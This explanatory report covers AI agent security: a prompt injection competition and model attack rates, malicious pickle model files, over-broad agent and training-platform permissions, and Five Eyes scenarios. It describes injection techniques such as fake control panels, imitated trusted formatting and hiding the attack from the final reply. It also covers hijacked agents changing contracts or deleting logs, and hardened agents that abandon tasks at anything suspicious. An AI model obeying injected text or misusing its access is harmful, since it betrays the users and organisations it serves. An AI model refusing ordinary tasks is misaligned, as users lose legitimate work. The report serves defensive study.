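Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested indirect prompt injections in a large public competition sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI developers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the results with staff from the institute and CAISI. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded.

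Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and let the participant write one piece of the outside material, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a code repository. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools for jobs like shopping or home automation, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a graphical interface through screenshots and mouse clicks. In a typical scenario, the attack had to make an email assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read. Usually the agent's final reply also had to show no sign of the attack, since many users read only that reply.

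Participants broke every model. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards these rates, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

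The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models to see whether attacks that worked on one model would work on others. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who manages to beat the strongest model therefore has an attack that works on many others. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks from a single template, a fake control panel for a simulation, and they succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

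Attacks that imitated the formatting around trusted instructions transferred about 30% of the time, among the highest rates of any technique. One would expect this if markers in the context work by learned association instead of a fixed rule.

The percentages don't measure the danger to a real company. Participants could see the conversation before they wrote their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Most real attackers would have to guess both. But participants had only one message in which to persuade the agent, and they asked for a verdict on only about a quarter of their attempts, with the rest counted as failures. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-message attacks, but warn that even a low rate matters for an agent that processes thousands of outside messages a day.

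### Newer models

The 13 models are now old, and newer ones do better. Developers usually report prompt injection tests in the system card they publish with a model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July card for Claude Opus 5. On Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect attacks, an attacker succeeded against it 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

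OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. Anthropic's card gives Sol a rate of 20.0%, so the two companies must have used different attacks or settings, and their results don't show that Astra is four times as vulnerable as Opus 5.

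Gray Swan's tracker allows a fairer comparison. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest attack success rate in late 2026, at 2.3% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, had a rate of 94.3%. The photo company, which downloaded an open-weight model, could therefore greatly reduce its risk by choosing a different one.

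A model can still be vulnerable after resisting every attack in a test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 worked in a web browser. By the same arithmetic as for the company's 3,000 old bug reports, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. This limit also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test. The same article cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

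Attackers have a strong incentive to try new methods. In tests that CAISI described in 2025, the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK institute then developed new attacks against that model, using one set of tasks to design them and another to test them, and the success rate rose to 81%. Later models may not be as easy to hijack, but the experiment shows why resistance to known attacks can be a poor guide to resistance to new ones.

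How often attacks succeed also depends on where the agent works. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that all 200 attempts to attack the model failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%.

### What a lower rate is worth

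An attacker's chances follow from the same arithmetic as a run of clean tests. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this comes to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent that resists 99.9% of attacks would therefore more likely than not fail at least once against someone who files a thousand bug reports. If the company cuts p to 0.01%, the chance falls to about 10%, but the attacker can raise it back to 63% by filing ten thousand. For small p, the chance depends almost entirely on the product of n and p, so if each attack is ten times less likely to work, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

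Whether that is enough depends on how easily an attacker can make many attempts without being noticed. Ten thousand bug reports from one stranger would probably attract attention. But an attacker could send one email to each of a million people who use the same kind of assistant, without targeting anyone twice, and expect about 1,000 successes at a success rate of p = 0.1%.

Published results show that real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts. The table compares these and the other measured rates with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

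| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are all lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, an attack might always work on one agent in 1,000 and never on the rest. The average success rate would then be 0.1% after one attempt on each agent and still 0.1% after a thousand, because repeated attempts never work on the other 999. Whenever the chance of success differs between targets, applying the formula to the average overestimates the success rate for repeated attempts.

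But the formula underestimates attackers who learn from their failures, because it assumes that the thousandth attempt is no better than the first. CAISI raised its success rate from 11% to 81% by studying the model. Anyone who finds an attack that works can also reuse it against other companies with the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked against, at least half worked again.

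Defenders can also learn from failed attacks. David C recommends logging what an agent does and investigating failed requests to its tools, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. Lowering an attack's success rate doesn't remove the flaw, but it is still worthwhile because it gives the defender more of these warnings before the first success.

### Repairs and their side effects

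A developer who learns of a flaw in a model can retrain the model, filter its inputs, or withdraw it. Retraining can mean starting from scratch with different data, which is expensive. More often it means fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights on a smaller set of examples chosen to change particular behaviour.

To defend against prompt injection, developers collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model built to attack other models, so that the company can find weaknesses before release faster than human testers could. OpenAI used this approach for Astra. On its internal tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. On an outside test, the Gray Swan attacks, failures fell by a factor of only about three. The two tests count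 failures differently, but the outside test is probably the better guide to unfamiliar attacks, because OpenAI's internal attacks came from the same automated system that it used for training.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily protect it better. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against a small model. They collected 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and 4,282 from the other, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each collection. When they tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies, the copy trained on the larger collection was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks at worst, compared with 11 of 40 for the other.

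Those 40 tasks are a small sample, and the researchers chose them because the original model had already failed at them. But the larger collection did worse in three of their four experiments. They attribute this to attack tools, which tend to find a trick that works and then reword it thousands of times, so the model learns to resist that trick and little else. By contrast, the programmer could fix the shop's search box with a parameterised query after seeing a single attack.

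Fine-tuning can also damage behaviour that worked before, because the same weights produce all of a model's behaviour and a developer cannot confine a change to the flaw. Zorz notes that agents hardened by standard methods may learn to abandon a task whenever something in the data looks suspicious. That would stop the stranger from altering the photo company's upload code, but it would also let him stop the agent from fixing the crash. This side effect isn't inevitable. The researchers trained agents to check whether each action served the user's request, and their hardened model completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%. But attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

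Patches for ordinary software can cause new faults too, but a programmer can look for them in the lines of code that changed. After fine-tuning a model, developers have to rely on tests. OpenAI, for example, tests new models with attacks that worked on earlier ones.

An input filter tries to catch hostile text before it reaches the model, without changing the model's weights. It is quick to add and update. Filters that look for known phrases are easy to evade, and David C advises against relying on them because an attacker can always find another wording. Filters that judge meaning are usually models themselves, so attackers can search for inputs that fool them too. They also reject some honest text. If a filter wrongly rejected 1% of the photo company's 200 daily reports, the company would lose two real reports every day.

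Safeguards around a model can still make a large difference. According to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, they reduced successful attacks on a browser agent from 31.5% of attempts to 0.5%. They helped much less for Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, where attackers who made 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time with safeguards and 78.6% without. To know how well a safeguard works, a company has to test it with its own agent and against persistent attackers.

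The surest way to repair a flawed model is to withdraw it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off or replace it for every customer at once. In this respect, hosted models are easier to repair than software on customers' computers, where a patch does nothing until somebody installs it. However, customers lose a model they depend on, and they have to test its replacement because it may behave differently.

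Developers of open-weight models don't have this option. Once they publish the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and Sinha and colleagues point out that the developers can no longer fix vulnerabilities in those copies. They can publish an improved version, just as a software company publishes a patch. This may work tolerably well against prompt injection, because the photo company is the likely victim and wants the improvement. It fails when the flaw is that the model will help someone commit a crime, because the criminal already has the old version and has no reason to replace it.

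### An older case: classifiers

Researchers knew that classifiers were vulnerable to adversarial examples well before they discovered prompt injection, and neither flaw has a complete fix. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The altered speed limit sign that a Tesla read as 85 was an adversarial example.

A simple classifier shows how tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose it computes a score by multiplying the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who changes every pixel by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, raises the score by

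ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|),

where d is the number of pixels. With a million pixels, an average weight of 0.01 (ignoring signs) and ε = 0.001, the score rises by 10, although nobody looking at the picture would notice a difference. Large image classifiers use more complicated calculations, but attackers can exploit the same build-up of small effects.

Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had studied adversarial examples for over a decade with little progress towards models that resist them. The missing boundary between instructions and data cannot be the whole reason models are hard to repair, because a road sign contains no instructions for an attacker to imitate. A classifier has learned from examples what a 35 on a road sign looks like, so it has no written definition that a programmer could correct.

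### Spectre and BGP

Conventional security also has flaws that nobody can completely fix, so the lack of a patch may not set models apart. Sinha and colleagues raise this point themselves and give two examples.

Spectre is a family of flaws in modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the processor's fast memory. An attacker's program can time certain operations to detect those traces and infer information it has no permission to read. Much of a processor's speed comes from this guessing, and Sinha and colleagues describe Spectre as generally considered unpatchable.

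Networks on the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to advertise which addresses they can reach. Its designers had networks accept these advertisements without checking them, so a network that falsely advertises the best route to a bank's addresses may receive traffic meant for the bank. Too many networks depend on BGP for anyone to replace it.

Engineers already manage both by blocking specific attacks where they can, making the rest harder, and adding other layers of protection. David C recommends a similar approach for prompt injection. A technology can still be usable even if it has a flaw that can't be patched.

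The comparison is weaker because these flaws remain unfixed for different reasons. Engineers understand how Spectre works, and they could build a processor that never guesses ahead if customers would accept a much slower one. They also know how to design a routing system that checks announcements, but would have to persuade thousands of networks to adopt it. The obstacles are speed, money and coordination. For prompt injection, nobody has yet shown how to build a language model that makes full use of a stranger's text and is certain never to follow the wrong instruction in it. Spectre and BGP are also exceptions in conventional security, where, as Sinha and colleagues observe, a small change to the code is often enough to fix a flaw. Many of the best-known flaws in models have no known fix.

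Sinha and colleagues think models have one advantage over BGP, because companies have not yet locked themselves into insecure designs. David C is less confident that this will last. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites whose builders had ignored the problem. He fears that companies are now adding language models to most of their applications in the same way, and that a similar wave of breaches may follow.

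## Is a model file data or a program?

The photo company downloaded its model from a website, and opening a model in some file formats runs code that a stranger may have written. An attacker could therefore break into the company before its agent reads any bug reports. Unlike prompt injection, this flaw has a known fix, which is to store the weights in a format that cannot contain code. Such a format has existed since 2022, but many developers still share models in older ones.

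### How loading a file can run code

A model file stores a model so that developers can keep and share it. For the toy spam filter, the file would need to hold three numbers and enough information to put them in the right places. Most machine learning developers work in Python, a programming language that includes a tool called pickle. Pickle saves objects, which are the pieces of data that a program builds in memory. It can save almost any object, so a developer can store a whole model, including its settings, with a single command.

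As Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PICKLEBALL*, a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a saved object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out in order. Some instructions supply a number or text. Others name a Python function and call it with inputs that the file also provides. Legitimate models need these calls. For example, a developer might keep the weights in a separate file and have pickle record the name of the function that reads it. When somebody loads the model, Python calls that function to load the weights into memory.

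The pickle interpreter does not check whether the functions named in a file have anything to do with models. An attacker can write a file that names a function for running operating system commands and includes a command for it to run. Python runs the command while loading the file, before the user gives the model any input. The file can also contain working weights, so the model may behave normally afterwards. Security specialists have warned about pickle since at least 2011.

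Hugging Face, which runs the largest model-sharing site, released an alternative named safetensors in 2022. According to its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the company wanted a way to share weights that could not run code. A safetensors file starts with a description of each table of numbers, including its name, dimensions and position in the file. The rest of the file is the numbers, which the loader only has to copy into memory. An attacker can fill the file with bad weights, but the format has no instruction for calling a function. This protects the user in the same way as a parameterised query protects a database, because the loader never treats the contents as commands.

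### Code that comes with the weights

A model's weights are useless without code that computes with them. Common libraries contain the code for well-known designs, but the developer of a new design often has to supply it. Model-sharing sites therefore let developers upload Python files with the weights. If the user turns on an option such as *trust_remote_code*, the user's library downloads and runs these files, even when the weights are in a safe format.

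In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) looked for such code on five sites. They found it in more than 45,000 repositories, including 36,697 of the 2,107,935 on Hugging Face (1.74%). The Hugging Face share is small but includes prominent models such as DeepSeek R1. Siddiq and colleagues also analysed about 600 online discussions among developers, and many participants believed that the option only let the library read descriptive information about a model. The documentation of PyTorch Hub, one of the five sites, warns more accurately that "models are programs".

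Some formats, such as SavedModel from Google's TensorFlow library, store the calculation inside the model file. Researchers have shown that an attacker can read files or run code by misusing some of the operations SavedModel allows, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks of this kind. Other formats, including those of the Python tool Joblib, use pickle and so have the same weakness, even though their file names differ.

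### What the code can reach

Code in a model file runs with the privileges of whoever loads it. If an engineer at the photo company first tries the model on her own computer, a hostile file could read everything her account can read, perhaps including customers' photos. On a machine that the company uses for training, it could copy the training data. If the program that holds the triage agent's access token and cloud key also loads the model, the code could read both from the environment variables. The attack doesn't depend on how the model responds to prompts, so a model that resists every prompt injection would be no safer.

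Ali and Case (2026) describe real examples of malicious model files in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. One file was disguised as the product of routine fine-tuning. When a user loaded it, it identified the user and the machine, read the list of accounts, collected the environment variables and sent the results to outside servers. Another read the administrator's command history, which can contain passwords typed into commands. It then opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run further commands on the victim's machine.

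### How common malicious files are

Ali and Case found these files with ModelShield, a detector that loads a model on an isolated machine, runs it on a made-up input and records the resulting requests to the operating system. It links each request to the step in loading or running the model that caused it, then compares the sequence of requests with 195 harmful patterns. It raises an alarm if a model reads a file of credentials, connects to an outside address and sends a similar amount of data, but not if the model only reads the file.

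Ali and Case first scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three sites in about six weeks of spring 2026. The detector found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and they classed two of these as real-world malware. A second scan, of 224,164 models on Hugging Face, ended in August and found another 105 malicious models, including two more cases of real-world malware. Across both scans, that is four cases in about 369,000 models, or roughly one in 92,000. Users had downloaded one of these four models 108 times in the three days before the detector found it. It was presented as a language model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but its file was only 10 kilobytes.

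The true number is probably higher, because the detector records only what a file does during the test. It would miss code that waits for a certain date or works only on Windows. On a collection that Kellas and colleagues assembled, it raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models but missed 37 of 84 malicious ones. That miss rate overstates the problem, since 23 of the 37 ran without doing any harm, usually just printing a message. Another nine needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked.

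Most scanners search a model file, without running it, for functions that attackers are known to use. They miss some malicious files and raise many false alarms. Ali and Case ran four such scanners on 10,000 models. Together the scanners flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed that eight of those were malicious.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) tracked 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a scanning company had flagged. It found references to 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 code repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Developers had also made 419 fine-tuned versions of flagged models, and 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face referred to them. But the flags came from an automated scanner, so some may be false alarms, and a model's name in a program's code does not prove that anybody loaded it. The most frequently mentioned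 model was one that Hugging Face provides for testing software. The figures show how far a malicious file could spread if it became popular, but they don't measure how many victims there have been.

Nguyen and colleagues also found 533 places where a program loaded a flagged pickle-based model without turning on a safeguard. In 272 of these, the loading function had no safeguard, and in the other 261 the programmer had left out or disabled an available one. Some of the 261 may be safe, because recent versions of PyTorch, the main library for building models, turn on their safeguard by default.

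Siddiq and colleagues searched the Python files that accompany models and found many weaknesses but no clear evidence of malware. One tool flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories that contain such files, but 78% of its warnings were about one low-risk programming habit. Another tool, which looks for traces of malware, mostly reported that files resembled a 3D graphics format. Of the five sites, only Hugging Face had documented automatic scanning for malware. None isolated a model's code from the rest of the user's computer.

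### Loading pickle files more safely

Developers who need a pickle file can use a loader that refuses unexpected functions. PyTorch's safeguard allows only a fixed list of functions that its own models need, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same principle for permissions in 1975.

A fixed list also blocks legitimate models that need other functions. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model that PyTorch's loader rejected. Their tool, PickleBall, makes a separate list for each library. It analyzes the library's source code to find the functions needed to rebuild its models, and allows only those. If a file refers to a forbidden function but never uses it, PickleBall substitutes a harmless stand-in and lets the model load.

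In a test on 84 malicious models, some real and some artificial, and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries, PyTorch's loader and PickleBall both blocked every malicious model. PyTorch's loader accepted 157 of the harmless models (62.3%). PickleBall accepted 201 (79.8%), and those models gave the same outputs as they did with an ordinary loader. PyTorch's loader worked for every model from 12 of the libraries and for none from the other four. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 came from two related image recognition libraries, where the main problem was that models referred to the same code by inconsistent names. Better handling of those names might remove most of the failures.

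Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might get past PickleBall by combining permitted functions to do something harmful, although they knew of no such attack. For a typical library, PickleBall had to allow about 60 functions when the models used only two, which gives an attacker more functions to combine. A format that cannot call functions avoids this problem.

### What a safe format leaves unsolved

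If the photo company's model has a backdoor in its weights, converting the file to safetensors preserves the backdoor because the weights don't change. PickleBall doesn't protect against backdoors either, and Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude them from its purpose. Malicious code in the file and a backdoor in the weights are independent dangers. A file can have either without the other, so one that is safe to load can still contain a backdoored model.

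An expert can read the code in a pickle file, but a model's weights contain nothing comparable to read. Hugging Face's scanner flagged suspicious functions in a popular model that finds names in English text. Kellas and colleagues established that the model was harmless through the tedious work of reading the file's instructions and comparing them with the source code of the library that had produced the file.

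A model file in a safe format can still be dangerous if the program that loads it has flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports several previously unknown flaws in software that advertises secure settings. These flaws let models run code, and the paper concludes that a file format cannot guarantee safe loading. Its survey also found that secure settings lead users to trust the software more than they should. Programmers can patch flaws in the loading program in the usual way, but users still have to refuse any untrusted Python files that come with the weights.

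### Why unsafe formats persist

Pickle was still common in March 2025, when Kellas and colleagues counted the formats in 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9% of them contained a pickle file. Each month, users downloaded repositories that offered no safer format more than 400 million times.

Developers still use pickle partly because it is convenient. Many learned to save models with PyTorch, which uses pickle, and a format that holds only numbers cannot store everything that some libraries put in their models. Converting a model is extra work for the publisher and sometimes fails, while most of the risk from pickle falls on the people who download the file. Converting an existing pickle file also requires opening it, preferably on an isolated machine without credentials.

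Compatibility with older software slows the change further. Publishers who switch to safetensors often leave the pickle file in the repository for users whose programs expect it. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, turned off PyTorch's safeguard because it would have stopped their own models from loading. Large developers now usually release language models in safe formats, but people who fine-tune them sometimes add a pickle file containing their training settings. Nguyen and colleagues examined 24 fine-tuned versions of one flagged sentiment classifier and found that only four had moved to safetensors.

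In April 2026 safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*, a safetensors maintainer and a Hugging Face executive describe the move as a step towards using a safe format "everywhere by default". A new default would help developers who never think about file formats, but it wouldn't convert the pickle files they have already published.

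## Why are models and agents given so much access?

Malicious code in a model file is limited to the access of the program that loads it, but that access is often broad. Training a model takes large amounts of data, so companies connect their training machines to their main data stores. Agents have broad access because nobody can list in advance all the tasks they will carry out for people.

### What training systems can reach

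An online shop's order page needs only one customer's record at a time, while a training job, the program that adjusts a model's weights, needs the whole dataset. If a bank trains a classifier to recognise fraudulent payments, the job may have to read millions of payments, most of them legitimate. Even a job with only the access it needs can therefore expose far more data than the order page. Training also needs expensive processors, which teams usually share, so one team's job may run alongside another's.

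In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes how the parts of a training system fit together. He works for X-Force Red, an IBM team that companies hire to test their defences by attacking them. Data scientists write their code in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results and can contain passwords for other services. The notebook starts the training job on rented cloud machines, which often have credentials for the company's data stores. The job saves the finished weights to a storage area. The best models also go into a registry, a catalogue from which the company chooses which models to use.

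These parts have to connect, so an attacker who gets into one can often reach the rest. In one of Hawkins's scenarios, the attacker takes over a data scientist's computer, finds the registry's password in a notebook and downloads a model. In another, the attacker can only edit files in a code repository, but the training machine automatically fetches the latest code and runs it, including the attacker's changes. Stealing a model from Amazon's SageMaker platform required only permission to read. Replacing the model with a malicious pickle file also required permission to write to the storage area.

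Many companies use a single platform for all these steps. Hawkins and Thompson argue in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* that the rush to adopt AI has left such platforms with weak controls and direct access to sensitive data lakes, which are large stores of a company's raw data. With one stolen key for the BigML platform, an attacker could download a company's private datasets. All of these scenarios begin with a stolen credential, so they show how much an attacker can reach with one but not how often attackers obtain them.

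### Vertex AI's powerful accounts

Google's Vertex AI is another such platform. *ModeLeak*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two flaws in it. Google has since fixed both.

One flaw in Vertex AI involved training jobs, which can run a customer's own code. Google ran these jobs under a service agent, an account it creates and manages so its services can work with a customer's data. A user who was only allowed to create jobs could submit one that opened a command line, and then act as the service agent. That account could read, write and delete all the data in the customer's project storage, and read every table in BigQuery, Google's database service for large datasets.

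The other flaw started with a malicious model. When the researchers deployed one in their own test project, its code ran under an account with read-only access. Copying a model requires only read access, so they were able to download every other model deployed in the project. They also copied the extra weights of fine-tuned language models, which Google's interface did not let users export.

Fixing these flaws did not make the service agents less powerful. Shparaga and Hasson (2026) reported in *Double Agent* that a user with a read-only role could open a command line on certain Vertex AI machines and take the service agent's access token, which gave read and write access to storage and BigQuery data. They found a similar route through the part of Vertex AI that runs agents. Google told them that the services were "working as intended" but passed the report to its product team.

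Two months later, Unit 42's *Double Agents* showed that the default account for agents could read all the stored data in a customer's project. Google responded by explaining the accounts more clearly in its documentation. It also advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs. This is ordinary least privilege, and it works for Vertex AI because these attacks have little to do with how models behave. A broad default saves customers from working out what each job needs, but it also gives more access to anyone who takes over the account.

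### Why least privilege is harder for an agent

Working out what an agent needs is harder. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and the cybersecurity agencies of the other Five Eyes countries (Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It lists the ability to accomplish "underspecified objectives" among the features that distinguish agents from earlier language model systems. The photo company bought its triage agent for that ability, because the company cannot know what users will report next week.

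Let R(t) be the set of rights that task t requires. If an agent has the same rights all the time, this standing grant G has to cover every task it might receive:

G ⊇ R(t₁) ∪ R(t₂) ∪ R(t₃) ∪ …

While an agent works on a task, it has no use for any access rights that the task doesn't require. But each new kind of task the agent is given may need more rights, and the agent then also has them during all its other tasks.

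The table lists the triage agent's rights and marks the ones it needs for two tasks: labelling a report as urgent or not, and repairing the crash in the upload code.

| Right | Label a report | Repair a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Read bug reports | yes | yes |
| Set a report's label | yes | no |
| Read the private code | no | yes |
| Change the private code | no | yes |
| Run commands | no | yes |
| Reach the internet | no | yes |
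| Start machines in the cloud account | no | yes |
| Read and change files stored in the cloud account | no | no |

The agent needs two of its eight access rights to label a report and another five to repair a crash. Neither task requires the eighth, which the agent has only because its cloud key gives access to the whole account. The company could issue a narrower key right away without losing anything. The five rights used for repairs are harder to remove, because the agent needs them for every crash it repairs.

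The company could instead give the agent the extra rights only for repairs, but then either the agent or a person must first read the report and decide whether it calls for a repair. If the agent decides, an attacker can write a report that influences the decision and so gets the agent the extra rights. If a person decides, the company loses some of the time it hoped to save. A rule in ordinary code would avoid both problems, but the company bought an agent because such rules could not handle what users write.

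Developers also tend to connect tools in bundles, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for linking models to tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) found that the official bundle for GitHub contained over 90 tools, and that most programs for running agents offered no easy way to turn off the dangerous ones. If the supplier later adds a tool that deletes repositories, nearly all of these programs will make it available to agents without asking the user. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, describes how permissions build up as developers request more for each new feature and don't give them up when they drop the feature.

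### How much access agents have

Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), a joint study with Oso, another security company, covered 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. According to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, workers used 4% of their permissions over 90 days, and 31% of workers could change or delete sensitive data. An agent that acts through an employee's account may inherit all of that employee's permissions, including the unused ones.

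Both companies sell products for managing permissions. A permission unused for 90 days may also still be necessary, for example to prepare the annual accounts. Even so, an agent with the same access as the employee it assists probably has far more than it needs.

Evidence about agents themselves comes mainly from programmers who publish their settings. For *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), the security company UpGuard collected 18,470 files in which users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, had listed what it could do without asking permission. Claude Code normally asks before it does something risky. According to SecurityBrief UK, the "1 in 5" in the title refers to developers who had allowed unrestricted deletion of files, which is only one of the four kinds of risky permission that the study highlighted.

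*Scanning the Harness* (2026) reports a much lower figure from a wider collection of coding agents. Only 2.5% of their setups let the agent run any command, or gave it broad access to a program that can run others. But many of those setups contained no permission settings. Among the 533 that had settings or scripts that run automatically, the share was 12.6%. The study counted permission to run any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything the user can do, even though it looks narrow, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

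Surveys suggest that companies do not know how much access their agents have. In a survey reported in Alger's *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (2026), 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, but only a third of agents had been set up that way. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which a security company commissioned, only 8% of respondents said that their agents never exceeded their intended permissions. Both surveys report opinions, and the respondents may not have checked. Oso and Cyera measured how much access people use, and the two studies of coding agents measured what users allow, but none of them shows what share of its own permissions an agent uses.

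### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its access. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), in which Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. Customers could also have the compiler save debugging information to a file of their choice. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One customer learned of this file and entered its name as the place for the debugging information. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because the compiler had permission to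 write to files in SYSX, and the debugging information overwrote the billing records.

The code that saved the debugging information was correct when its programmer wrote it, and became dangerous only when someone gave the compiler access to the directory. Hardy sees the basic problem as the compiler having authority from two sources. Tymshare had authorised it to write the statistics, and the customer had authorised it to write the debugging file. When the compiler tried to open a file, it had no way to specify which authority it was using.

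Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of typing the file's name. A customer without access to BILL could not give the compiler a capability for it.

The company allows the triage agent to change code, but it only allows the stranger to file a report. If a hostile report prompts the agent to make a change, that change still reaches the repository under the company's authority.

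Hardy's solution is harder to apply here. The compiler received the customer's file name as a separate input, so engineers could tie it to the customer's authority. A model processes the company's instructions and the stranger's report together to produce an edit request, and the request doesn't show which of them caused it. An engineer could give the agent a capability for the repository, but the agent would still have to decide whether to use it for the company or the stranger.

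### Three scenarios from the Five Eyes guidance

The guidance illustrates these risks with invented scenarios. In one, an organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on this one's decisions. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker uses carefully written requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do, and this sets off no alarms.

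Nobody in the organisation would have given the minor tool permission to make payments, but it gained that power because it could influence an agent that had permission. A security review that judges each component by its own permissions would miss this. To catch it, the review would have to treat every source of text the agent reads as a possible way into the financial systems.

In another scenario, an agent that installs security patches can write to almost any file on the company's devices. A dishonest employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, which record the network traffic the company let through. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs and it doesn't check whether the employee is on the team authorized to request this.

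In the remaining scenario, a customer support agent trusts an outside scheduling tool. The agent keeps using permission decisions from when it started, even for actions that should be checked each time. An attacker who takes over the tool can therefore reach customers' accounts, and then the agents that handle billing and refunds. The outdated checks are a conventional mistake, and programmers can fix them. The patching agent's problem is harder, because an honest administrator might make the same two requests in the same words.

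### Why the logs look normal

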